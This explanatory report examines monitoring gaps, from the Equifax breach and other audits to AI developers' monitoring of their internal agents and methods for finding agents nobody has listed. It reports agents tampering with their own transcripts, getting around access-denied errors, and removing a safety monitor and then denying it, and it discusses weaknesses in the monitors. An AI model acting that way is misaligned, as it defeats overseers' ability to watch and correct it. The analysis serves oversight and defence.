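In 2017, attackers stole personal information about at least 145.5 million Americans from Equifax. The company had installed a device to inspect network traffic for signs of an attack, but the device was not inspecting encrypted traffic. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) reconstructs the events from the company's documents and interviews with its staff.

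The attackers got in through a website where people could dispute errors in their credit reports. On 8 March the government warned of a weakness in software that the site used. Equifax passed the warning on to its administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for the site did not receive it. The company scanned its network a week later, but the scan missed the problem, and the theft began on 13 May.

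Most traffic to and from a website is encrypted, so an inspection device needs a valid digital certificate, a kind of electronic identity document, to read it. The certificate on Equifax's device had expired, so the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. The attackers used encrypted connections to send their commands and remove the data. They ran about 9,000 database queries over roughly 76 days.

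On 29 July an administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate. Inspection resumed, and the administrator recognized signs of an intrusion. The device could evidently have detected the attack much earlier if it had been inspecting the traffic.

The fault lasted so long partly because the device let traffic pass uninspected after its certificate expired, so the website kept working and customers noticed nothing. If the device had blocked all encrypted traffic instead, the site would have gone down and somebody would have fixed the certificate that day. Many organizations would reject that design because every lapse in maintenance would cause an outage. But an organization that lets traffic pass uninspected needs another signal that inspection has stopped, such as an alert when the number of inspected connections falls to zero.

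Official accounts disagree about how long the certificate had been out of date. Equifax officials told GAO that it expired about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarizes a report by the committee's Republican staff, puts the lapse at 19 months. Part of the difference could come from counting to different dates, since the repair came about two and a half months after the theft began, but that leaves more than six months unexplained.

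The House investigators also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring domains critical to its business, so it is hard to treat the failure as a single oversight. Some staff knew about the general problem. On 20 January 2017, almost four months before the theft began, they noted in an internal tracker that inspection devices lacked certificates, "limiting visibility to web-based attacks", according to the House report as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Equifax Data Breach Could Have Been Entirely Preventable* (2018). Equifax did not close the gap until July.

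Equifax said that the House report contained significant inaccuracies and that the company had too little time to review it before publication, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). GAO did not independently test the company's security. The House and GAO accounts nevertheless agree that an expired certificate prevented Equifax from seeing the theft.

The attackers had not damaged or erased the logs on Equifax's affected systems, so investigators could use them to reconstruct the commands and estimate whose data had been taken. Unlike the Census Bureau, where the record was missing, Equifax had a record of the attack while it was happening, but the control that should have drawn attention to it was not working.

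### Accounts and passwords that open too much

Storing passwords unencrypted made the theft at Equifax much worse. The dispute website needed three databases. While searching those systems, the attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to get into 48 more databases unrelated to the site. Equifax had not isolated its databases from one another, so a valid password was enough to reach them. Someone reviewing the website's permissions might have listed three databases and missed the other 48.

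At JPL, the attackers used an outside partner's account. JPL had set up a gateway for foreign space agencies, contractors and universities working on shared missions, but did not limit each partner to the systems it was approved to use. NASA also had no security agreement with the account's user, who had access under a less detailed mission agreement that did not describe the security controls that would protect the systems. Because the account was legitimate, an audit that looked only for expired or unknown accounts would have passed it.

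Security staff may also have too little access. The Census Bureau's scanning team could not properly check the remote-access servers because it lacked their passwords. An organization that denies a monitor access to a system, perhaps out of caution, creates another gap in oversight. Read-only access is enough for most monitoring and carries much less risk than permission to make changes.

The inspectors at Saginaw found problems with the protection of privileged accounts, meaning those with administrator powers, and with verifying the identities of vendors and contractors. The department had dealt with both by the time the inspectors published their findings.

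The Equifax and JPL cases show how much access one credential can give, but not how many old or leaked keys still work. A list of accounts doesn't show this either, because it records which keys ought to exist, while copies may remain in files, messages and old backups. An auditor would have to find and test those copies, then group the working keys by what they allow, because one key that can delete a customer database matters more than a hundred that read a public calendar.

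### Inventories of AI

Government auditors have also checked whether US agencies know what AI they use. Sumability's *Federal Agencies Lagging in AI Management and Transparency*, a short secondhand summary of a watchdog's report, states that 20 of 23 agencies reported more than 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Five of the 20 provided comprehensive information, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate inventories.

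"Incomplete" can mean that a system is missing, or that an agency listed it but left out some of the details. The summary does not separate the two. The difference is important for oversight because someone can follow up on a blank field but won't know to ask about a system that isn't listed.

Even a perfect inventory of this kind would miss much of an organization's agent activity, because it lists uses rather than individual agents. An agency might record "processing benefit claims" as one use, whether it involves a single program that sorts letters or 200 agents that can approve payments. The entry might not show which credentials the agents hold or whether anything monitors them. The inventory would also include planned uses that are not yet running, and it would probably omit an agent that an employee had started without telling anyone.

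Federal AI inventories test whether an agency can identify where it uses AI, whereas an outside assessment of an AI developer can cover how closely the company monitors what its agents do.

### Which findings carry over to agents

| Gap | What appeared to be in order | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **JPL:** an unauthorized computer on the network | A rule that only registered devices could connect | About 10 months from break-in to discovery | An intrusion |
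| **Altoona:** about 1,050 devices missing from the inventory | Automated inventory systems | Unclear | Inspectors' own count |
| **Census Bureau:** logs sent to a retired system | Servers set to send logs | More than 18 months | An attack and the review that followed |
| **Equifax:** encrypted traffic not inspected | An inspection device in place | At least 10 months before the theft, by the company's account | A routine equipment check |

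In all four cases, the organization had a rule or tool that should have prevented the gap. The tool stopped covering something, or the rule stopped matching what people did, and work continued as usual. The same can easily happen with agents. If a company moves its agents to a new platform but the monitor keeps reading the old platform's logs, it will report no problems because the agents' activity no longer appears there. The company can test for this by having an agent perform a harmless action that should trigger an alert, then checking that the alert reaches a person.

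The lesson from Equifax applies most directly to companies that monitor agents through network traffic. An agent on a laptop usually sends its requests to an outside AI model over an encrypted connection, and a device that inspects those requests would need a valid certificate, as Equifax's did.

The device counts apply much less well to agents. A hospital computer stays on the network for years and responds when a scanner contacts it. An agent may run for ten minutes inside a program that the organization has approved, and one laptop may run none or fifty. The scan at Altoona would have counted that laptop once either way. A company could have a complete record of its hardware and no record of its agents, so the 42% of devices missing at Altoona is very weak evidence of what share of an organization's agents would be missing from its list.

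Auditors visit once a year or less. That is often enough to find a server that has been sending its logs to the wrong place for 18 months, but an agent that an employee starts on Monday and deletes on Friday will rarely be running during an audit. Auditors can still examine what the agent leaves behind, including its credentials and any accounts it created, which may stay usable long after the agent is deleted.

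Auditors of agents also have to ask who could have changed the logs. Intruders who broke into JPL in 2011 gained the ability to alter system logs to hide their actions, and some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their own transcripts in 2026. GAO's logging audit mostly measured whether agencies kept the required records. An auditor could check an agent's log against a record outside the agent's control, such as the database's own list of changes.

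## How much of their own agents' activity do AI developers monitor?

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it monitored more than 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local setups, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The figure did not cover the evaluations behind the July break-in at Hugging Face.

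The monitor runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model and reads the whole record of a session: the instructions and the agent's replies, written reasoning, tool use and tool results. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, categorizes anything suspicious, rates its severity and alerts staff. People read only the sessions it flags, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they see.

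*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests by METR, giving monitors access to the agents' reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

### What OpenAI's monitor flagged

In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing it. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent coherently scheming against its instructions. The rate of moderate alerts was at most about one per 20,000 sessions, if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million.

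In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them. The PocketOS agent also looked for a way around an obstacle, so the behavior is not limited to one company's models.

A low alert rate can mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed misbehavior. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor missed in real traffic. As indirect evidence, it noted that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own and had scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code. But OpenAI considers the test easier than real work in several respects, and GovAI points out that matching employees'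 reports is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

### What the 99.9% left out

OpenAI measured its monitoring coverage as a share of its internal coding agents' traffic. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it had focused monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs because it considered them the riskiest. It had not monitored every training run or other workload in which models used tools. This ranking was defensible, since a coding agent works with real company systems while an agent under evaluation is meant to stay in a sandbox, but it depended on the sandbox containing the agent.

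*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how two outside researchers, one from METR and one from the safety organization Redwood Research, estimated how much agent activity OpenAI monitored. They worked inside the company from 21 July to 11 August and examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July. They could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

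Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) details their estimates. Most are shares of traffic "eligible" for monitoring, meaning traffic that OpenAI intended a monitor to read. Errors, bugs or an overloaded system could still keep some of it from reaching the monitor.

| Activity at OpenAI | Share monitored | When |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal coding agents**, by OpenAI's account | More than 99.9% | March 2026 |
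| **Internal agents running Codex**, OpenAI's coding tool | 99.2% eligible, with about 10% of that probably missed | Eligibility as of 21 July, the missed share from May to July |
| **Agents using OpenAI's Responses API**, with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | 75% to 94% eligible | As of 21 July |
| **Agents on an internal research service** | Unknown, because METR could not measure the service's size | As of 21 July |
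| **Reinforcement learning**, in which models train by trial and reward | Not covered, though OpenAI had monitored some runs between March and June | As of 21 July |
| **The evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident** | None | July 2026 |

Together, the two estimates suggest that a monitor read about 89% of Codex traffic (90% of 99.2%). That would leave about 11% unread, more than a hundred times the 0.1% in the March announcement. The announcement may still have been correct, since the periods differ and the 10% is uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it. But the difference shows how far actual coverage can fall short of intended coverage. OpenAI's staff had found the problem before the researchers arrived and fixed it during the visit.

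OpenAI's descriptions also vary. In its August account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it had monitored "a significant majority" of internal coding agent usage beforehand, a much weaker claim than the 99.9% figure. It did not explain the change.

Some findings were reassuring. The monitor appeared to fail on less than 0.2% of requests and, with minor exceptions, saw everything the agents saw. But the researchers also found several weaknesses that could in principle have let agents escape monitoring. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the researchers it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood have not checked this.

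The public knows only part of what the researchers learned. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff. METR's and Redwood's leaders received a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted. METR had agreed in advance to publish only a brief account, from which OpenAI could remove anything it considered sensitive. METR endorses each finding it published but had no independent right to describe what OpenAI removed.

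### Anthropic

In March 2026, METR had one staff member, David Rein, spend three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR (2026) reported that some agent traffic was much less likely than the rest to reach a monitor. It also reported that a bug had left calls to subagents unmonitored, and that Anthropic fixed the bug less than a day after Rein found it.

Rein expected Anthropic's monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend), probably within days or weeks. He thought it was much less likely to catch any given attack. An undetected attack could prepare for a larger one later. METR nevertheless concluded that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

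Rein's confidence rested partly on the agents not knowing which attacks would defeat Anthropic's safeguards. He gave models 32 ideas for attacks, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model scored 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A human specialist scored about 90% on a sample of 12. Rein described this as relying on "security by obscurity", and expected that misaligned agents trained on the relevant code could get away with serious attacks. The reassurance is therefore likely to weaken as models improve, even if Anthropic changes nothing.

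Anthropic publishes more about how well its monitors work than about how much activity they cover. According to Charnock and colleagues, it has reported catch rates above 80%, but it acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which software summarizes flagged activity and people review it. It sometimes changes the filters between those stages without measuring how many real problems the new filters discard.

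Anthropic also reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. Oversight of the others relies more on monitoring, so a figure for how much of their activity is monitored would be more useful than an average over all agents.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others

GovAI knew of no company except Anthropic and OpenAI that had published anything about its after-the-fact monitoring of internal agents. This suggests there is no public figure for how much of their agents' activity Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft monitor. Outsiders cannot tell whether these companies monitor their agents closely.

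Google and Meta have told METR more than they have told the public. Both took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, and answered a detailed questionnaire that covered monitoring. The four companies could not approve or block the report, but METR still left out some supporting context without marking each omission. xAI did not take part.

Google has also described "policy engines", programs that check each action an agent proposes and then allow it, block it or ask the user to confirm. These limit what an agent can do, but having one does not by itself show how much of the agent's activity a monitor reviews.

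Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for gaps in what developers publish. They built a profile of a typical developer from safety frameworks, regulations and other public documents, then applied methods that engineers use to analyze hazards in complex systems. The documents were fairly detailed about sandboxes, access controls and monitoring, but much vaguer about who is in charge. They named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody who could reduce, pause or restrict it.

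Companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. But in June, responders at OpenAI traced an alert to a running test and let the test continue. This incident shows why an outsider would want to know who has the authority to stop a test.

### What GovAI asks companies to publish

GovAI makes five recommendations for reporting on after-the-fact monitoring. Several involve synthetic attacks, which are transcripts a company writes to resemble a misaligned agent's harmful behavior. The company feeds these transcripts to its monitors and counts how many the monitors catch.

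GovAI wants companies to report, for each kind of use, the fraction of model outputs they monitor. In early July, such a report from OpenAI would have shown a high figure for coding agents and, if it had listed cybersecurity evaluations separately, zero for the tests then under way. A single average could have hidden the lack of monitoring in those tests, especially if coding agents produced most of the outputs.

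The figures would be even more useful if companies specified which monitors they used. Charnock and colleagues explain that developers often use monitors that are cheap to run on most activity and keep the strongest for activity they consider high-risk. Two companies could both report 95% coverage even if one uses a capable model throughout and the other relies mostly on a simple filter.

**Attacks that reach a person.** Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often the flagged transcripts pass the later filters. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 attacks and a filter then discards 30 of the 80 as probable false alarms. The published rate would be 80%, but GovAI's proposed figure, the share of attacks that reach a person, would be 50%.

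Reviewers can dismiss a real attack, perhaps because they have seen hundreds of false alarms that week or lack the context to understand it. A company could measure how often reviewers escalate attacks by mixing synthetic ones into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewers. A low escalation rate would suggest that reviewers need better training or fewer false alarms, and monitoring more activity would not fix the problem.

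**The delay before detection.** OpenAI's 30-minute review target in March was measured from the end of a session. If an agent did something harmful an hour into a four-hour session, a review that met the target could come three and a half hours after the damage. GovAI's measure would start at the attack, so it would include the time the agent kept working before the review began. Ideally, a company should publish its slowest cases as well as the average, because an attacker needs only one long delay.

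**Realistic attacks.** The figures for review and escalation are only as good as the attacks used to produce them. At Anthropic, Rein asked models to devise attacks and found most of the attacks very poor, partly because they used tricks that fool people but not other models. A company that tested its monitors on attacks like these could report an excellent catch rate and still learn little about whether the monitors would catch a competent attacker. Publishing a few of the attacks, or letting outsiders write some, would help readers judge the rate.

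Some of this information could help an agent trying to avoid detection. If Anthropic's protection depends partly on obscurity, publishing a detailed account of unmonitored activity could weaken its monitoring. But broad categories carry much less risk than technical details, and a sufficiently capable agent may discover the gaps anyway. A company could also give outside evaluators the full breakdown and publish a less detailed one.

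### Letting outsiders in

In what Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access to the company's systems, staff and documents as employees who assess similar risks. The evaluators usually work in the company's offices and can check figures that nobody could verify from published documents.

METR spent three weeks at Anthropic on the first such assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. METR and Redwood then carried out two at OpenAI in July and August, one of the monitoring system and one of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's staff already knew that some eligible Codex traffic was going unread, but the assessment of the monitoring system gave the public an estimate of how much, roughly a tenth.

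The incident investigation was planned for two days on site but took six. The message board alone had 1.2 million entries, and AI models used roughly $400,000 in API credits helping with the analysis, according to Charnock and colleagues. The investigators used the models for free, but an evaluator who had to pay might have read far less.

Since these assessments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis and giving them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman later promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed only general support.

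The value of these promises depends on their terms. Amodei proposed letting a company redact security details, trade secrets, legally privileged material and other parties' confidential information, but not findings just because they were unfavorable. OpenAI had much wider redaction rights over METR's October account. As of early November, METR's list of its work included reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report but no second on-site exercise at the company. Other evaluators may have been working there.

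Companies have several reasons to hesitate to let evaluators work in their offices. Evaluators may overhear plans or see code unrelated to the assessment. Escorts and company-owned computers reduce this risk, and OpenAI used both. Evaluators are also targets for attackers, which is a reason to keep the evidence on the developer's premises. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

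Legal exposure is harder to manage. Charnock and colleagues cite a US court order that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that invites evaluators in could likewise create evidence for a future lawsuit, a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would provide no assurance. But as long as participation is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse.

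Assessments also take staff time on both sides, and few organizations are qualified to do them. METR took part in all three early assessments.

The most serious objection is that findings go out of date. METR published its account of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, three months after the date it described, and by then OpenAI had substantially changed its rules. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They compare this to US nuclear power, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Inspectors who stay for years may grow too close to the people they inspect, so inspectors based elsewhere would need to check their findings.

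### What changed after July 2026

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The rule would have covered the evaluations behind the July incident. On 7 August, OpenAI extended it to all tool use by its next model, Astra, including ordinary internal work, after concluding that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities.

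In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, the fragment of text a model writes at one step. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Responders on 27 June knew which test had caused the alert, but that would no longer be enough to let the run continue.

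On 19 July, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. The rule would have required them to pause the runs within 30 minutes of a page unless they had ruled out a real breach. The rule still depends on people doing what the company expects, and an agent that already has a powerful credential can do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants the most severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which would fill one of the gaps Carlucci and colleagues found.

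OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. That gives the company a reason to limit monitoring to its more capable models. But the capability threshold does not account for permissions, and a less capable model with a working access key can still delete a database.

Agents may also interfere with their monitors. Constantin notes an October report that an Astra agent at OpenAI had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The same month, METR urged developers to treat the tools that record and display agents' behavior as critical to security, because AI systems had begun covering up evidence of misbehavior. A developer following this advice would have to restrict which agents can change its monitors and count any period when a monitor was off as a gap in coverage.

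METR's exercise did not examine the expanded system, so its estimates cannot show how much of OpenAI's agent activity the August rules have brought under monitoring.

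## How can an organization find what it is not watching?

An agent that is missing from the inventory usually leaves traces. It may connect to an AI service, use a credential, run on an employee's laptop, add to a bill or change code. Each kind of trace reveals only some agents, so a search should produce a list of the agents it found and an estimate of how many it missed.

### Where agents leave traces

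An organization can start with network traffic, because most agents send requests to an AI model over the internet. Security products compare the destinations of those requests with a catalog of known services. Microsoft's catalog has more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis, but the product can't discover an application that isn't in it. Traffic also doesn't show which program on a laptop made a connection, so an approved assistant and an unapproved script look the same if they use the same model. A laptop at home may bypass the company's network, and an agent whose model runs on the same machine may send no outside traffic.

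Login and permission records are the best place to look for agents with active permissions, because they show which accounts and applications can open a database and when each last did so, wherever the program runs. But an agent that uses an employee's login appears in the records as that employee, and five programs that share a key appear as one. Unusual activity sometimes reveals an agent, such as a payroll clerk's account opening 4,000 files at three in the morning, but a slower agent that works during office hours would not stand out.

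A list of the software installed on employees' machines will include most commercial agents but few home-made ones. On one workstation, Canale and Soulis found six kinds of evidence of the coding agent Claude Code, including its program files, settings and history. A home-made Python agent produced only two, a connection to an AI service and a shell (the program that runs typed commands), and both were visible only while the agent was running. Software that continuously records every program and connection could catch such an agent, but it produces far more data and monitors employees' work much more closely.

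Bills and expense claims show which AI services an organization pays for. A bill that rises tenfold in a month suggests that a program is using the service, since people can't type that much. But bills don't show free services, subscriptions that employees buy with their own money, or models that run on the organization's own machines. They also tend to give one total per account, which could cover one agent or fifty.

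Coding agents often leave marks in code repositories, such as settings files or a signature on the changes they make. In a study of 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, cited by Canale and Soulis, researchers with access to the code could only estimate that between 22.2% and 28.7% used coding agents. Searching a repository also won't find an agent that never writes code to it, such as one that answers customers' emails.

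### A detector and its look-alikes

A security team can't reliably identify agents by behavior alone, because ordinary software can also stay connected to an outside service and run commands on the computer. An installer, for example, downloads packages and runs commands to set them up. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioral twin" for a program that behaves exactly like an agent but connects to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A rule that considers only behavior has to flag both programs or neither.

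The Windows detector also checks which service a program is connected to. Its catalog has 184 entries for AI services and 39 known tools. If a program is connected to a known AI service and has started a shell, the detector reports a probable agent.

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads. The AI components lacked the full abilities of an agent; one example is a script that queries a model but has no tools. Three of the ordinary workloads behaved the same way as agents in the test. Most of the synthetic agents contacted real AI services with invalid keys, so no model answered, and sent harmless commands to a shell. Each program ran for about half a minute while the detector scanned three times. The researchers repeated the whole set five times on one workstation with an ordinary user's rights, and compared the detector with three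 simpler methods.

| Method | Agents found in most runs (of 12) | Ordinary workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Names of known products** | 0 | 0 |
| **Behavior of programs that run scripts** | 9 | 4 |
| **Behavior of any program** | 10 | 4 |
| **Canale and Soulis's detector** | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation, but the detector flagged none of these. It found ten of the twelve agents in every run and the other two in three of the five runs. It also reported all three components.

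One of the two harder-to-detect agents connected only intermittently, calling its AI service every ten seconds and closing the connection after five. The researchers scanned it 40 times at random intervals to measure how visible it was. The detector reported it in 15 scans, or 38%, with a 95% range of 23% to 54%.

Repeated scans considerably improve the odds of detection. If such an agent worked all day and each scan had an independent 38% chance of detecting it, eight hourly scans would find it at least once about 98% of the time. If it worked for only ten minutes a day, the daily chance would fall to about 6%. Scans also need random timing. In the main test, the scans and the agent's calls both followed regular schedules and stayed synchronized. In a repeat of the test with administrator rights, the detector missed this agent all five times. Administrator rights let the detector see more,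 so timing caused the misses.

Long-running agents can be hard to detect for a different reason. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector has to identify the services from the computer's temporary record of the names it has looked up. In a separate experiment, 12 long-lived connections to such services all stayed open, but after about five minutes the detector could not identify any of them. An hourly scan would usually miss agents like these. The main test ran the detector seconds after each agent started, so it measured the detector in favorable conditions.

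Even in those conditions, detecting 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and no false alarms in 9 workloads is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 34%. These ranges also assume that the test programs are a random sample of real ones, but the researchers built or chose them, and they corrected the detector after earlier versions flagged one of the ordinary workloads and missed four of the agents.

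The test is more useful for showing how each method fails. Rules based only on simple behavior can't separate an agent from its twin, however many cases a researcher tries. The detector can't identify every AI service, and it missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. A company could use these findings to decide which searches to combine, but it would need a trial on its own machines to learn what share of its agents the detector finds.

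### Estimating what two lists both miss

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for lists. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating the defects each inspector finds as one catch.

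Suppose a scan of laptops finds 120 agents, a search of permission records finds 90, and 60 are on both lists. The organization then knows of 150 agents (120 + 90 − 60). The laptop scan found 60 of the 90 agents on the permission list, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all agents, the total is 180, and 30 agents are on neither list.

Chapman's formula makes a small correction to this reasoning, which matters most when the counts are low:

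N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of agents on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. In the example, N is 121 × 91 / 61 − 1 = 179.5, so about 30 agents are on neither list. The usual 95% range for the total is 161 to 198, or 11 to 48 agents on neither list.

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists the assumptions behind a two-list estimate. The population must not change between the counts, the marks must stay on and be readable, the lists must be independent, and every member must have the same chance of being counted. All four assumptions can fail for agents. For example, an employee may delete an agent between the two searches, or an agent may have a different name on each list. If staff failed to recognize 10 of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise from 180 to about 215. False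 entries also raise the estimate. If 10 of the 30 agents found only in the permission records were ordinary scripts, the estimate should have been about 160.

The most dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. This happens when both searches tend to find the same agents, usually because some agents are easy to find by any method. Suppose the organization has 250 agents, of which 100 are commercial products and 150 are home-made scripts. The laptop scan finds 90 of the products and 30 of the scripts, and the permission search finds 60 products and 30 scripts. If the searches are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 54 products and 6 scripts. The lists again contain 120 and 90 agents with 60 on both, so the formula again gives 180. That estimate implies 30 unseen agents, but there are actually 100, and 96 of them are scripts.

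Estimating each group separately would recover most of the difference, giving about 100 products and 136 scripts. This works only if the organization knows which differences matter and has enough agents in each group.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they count disease cases. In France, the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it to other registers, so a case on one list is more likely to be on another. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because researchers can't tell from two lists alone whether the lists depend on each other. In *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis*, the researchers used a second formula as well as Chapman's because the second is less affected by this dependence.

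Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on the logs of AI agents. The test estimated the number of missing actions, which poses a similar difficulty to estimating the number of missing agents. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and, for 15 to 45 seconds, shut down the programs that collected two of the logs, so some actions went unrecorded. A separate ledger, which the estimate did not use, supplied the true count.

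When the estimate used only the two logs, which failed at the same time, its 95% range contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. On average the estimate was 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Theodoro then added a different kind of record, the final state of the systems the agents had changed, and the range contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing problems on the laptop running the test. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

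The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that the final state could not show. The range then contained the true count in only 19% of trials but was barely wider than before, so the result looked almost as precise. Theodoro concludes that people have to review how the logs work to check whether the conditions for a reliable estimate hold, because the estimate doesn't show when they fail. All the live runs used one setup and shared a pool of recorded sessions, so the 97% is not a success rate for other organizations.

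An organization should choose searches that fail for different reasons. For example, combining a laptop scan with a check of a database's permission records is better than running two laptop scanners that use the same catalog.

Even a good pair of searches can't be used to estimate how many agents neither search can detect. Suppose 70 more agents run in an outside cloud service under employees' own logins, where neither search can detect them. The two lists would stay the same, and so would the estimate of 180. An accurate report would give 180 as the estimated number of agents of the kinds these searches can find.

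### Planted agents and random samples

An organization can test a search more directly by planting harmless agents and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 24 out of 30, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 61% to 92%. If a laptop scan with that detection rate found 120 real agents, the estimated total would be about 150, with a range of 130 to 195. The capture-recapture example put the scan's detection rate at two thirds, which is within the 61% to 92% interval, so the two methods would not contradict each other.

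The result depends heavily on what the organization plants. Suppose 20 of the 30 were commercial products and the search found all of them, but only 4 of the 10 home-made scripts. The overall rate would be 80%, while the rate for scripts would be 40%, with a range of 12% to 74%. If most of the real unknown agents are scripts, the 40% is much more relevant, but ten planted scripts are too few to measure it well.

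Someone outside the search team should choose the planted agents and run them at different times, some for only a few minutes. The agents should have no live permissions. The organizer also needs a list of where they are so that they can all be removed and none becomes another forgotten system.

If a careful search of a random sample of n machines finds no agents, the 95% upper limit on the share of all machines that have one is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 300 laptops, the limit is 1%, because if 1% of laptops had an agent, a random sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time. In a company with 10,000 laptops, about 100 could still have agents even if a sample of 300 had none.

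This limit holds only if the check never misses an agent. If the check finds only 80% of agents, the limit rises to 1.25%, or 125 laptops. If it finds 38%, as in the test with the intermittent agent, the limit is about 2.7%, or roughly 270 laptops. The sample must also be random. Checking 300 laptops whose owners volunteered would reveal little about the others, since an employee with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer.

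### Does searching drive use out of sight?

Employees who expect a search may hide what they are doing, which would make the next search less reliable. The evidence for this is mostly opinion. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations. Several warned that strict bans could push employees onto personal devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations". The study did not measure whether bans had this effect.

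Only one organization reported no unapproved use of AI, and it credited early, comprehensive blocking. The blocking may have worked, or employees may have switched to their phones, and activity on the organization's network would look much the same either way.

The leaders also reported no unapproved agents, some of them emphatically. This is weak evidence that none existed, because the monitoring they described mainly covered visits to public AI services and uploads of company data. One leader said staff had been building their own AI tools for searching documents, and management found out only when the builders wanted to share them.

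An organization can search for unreviewed systems without banning them, and the effect of the search probably depends on what happens to the people it identifies. If the first employee identified loses a useful tool and gets a warning, colleagues have a reason to hide theirs, whereas helping that employee make the tool safe would give them a reason to come forward.

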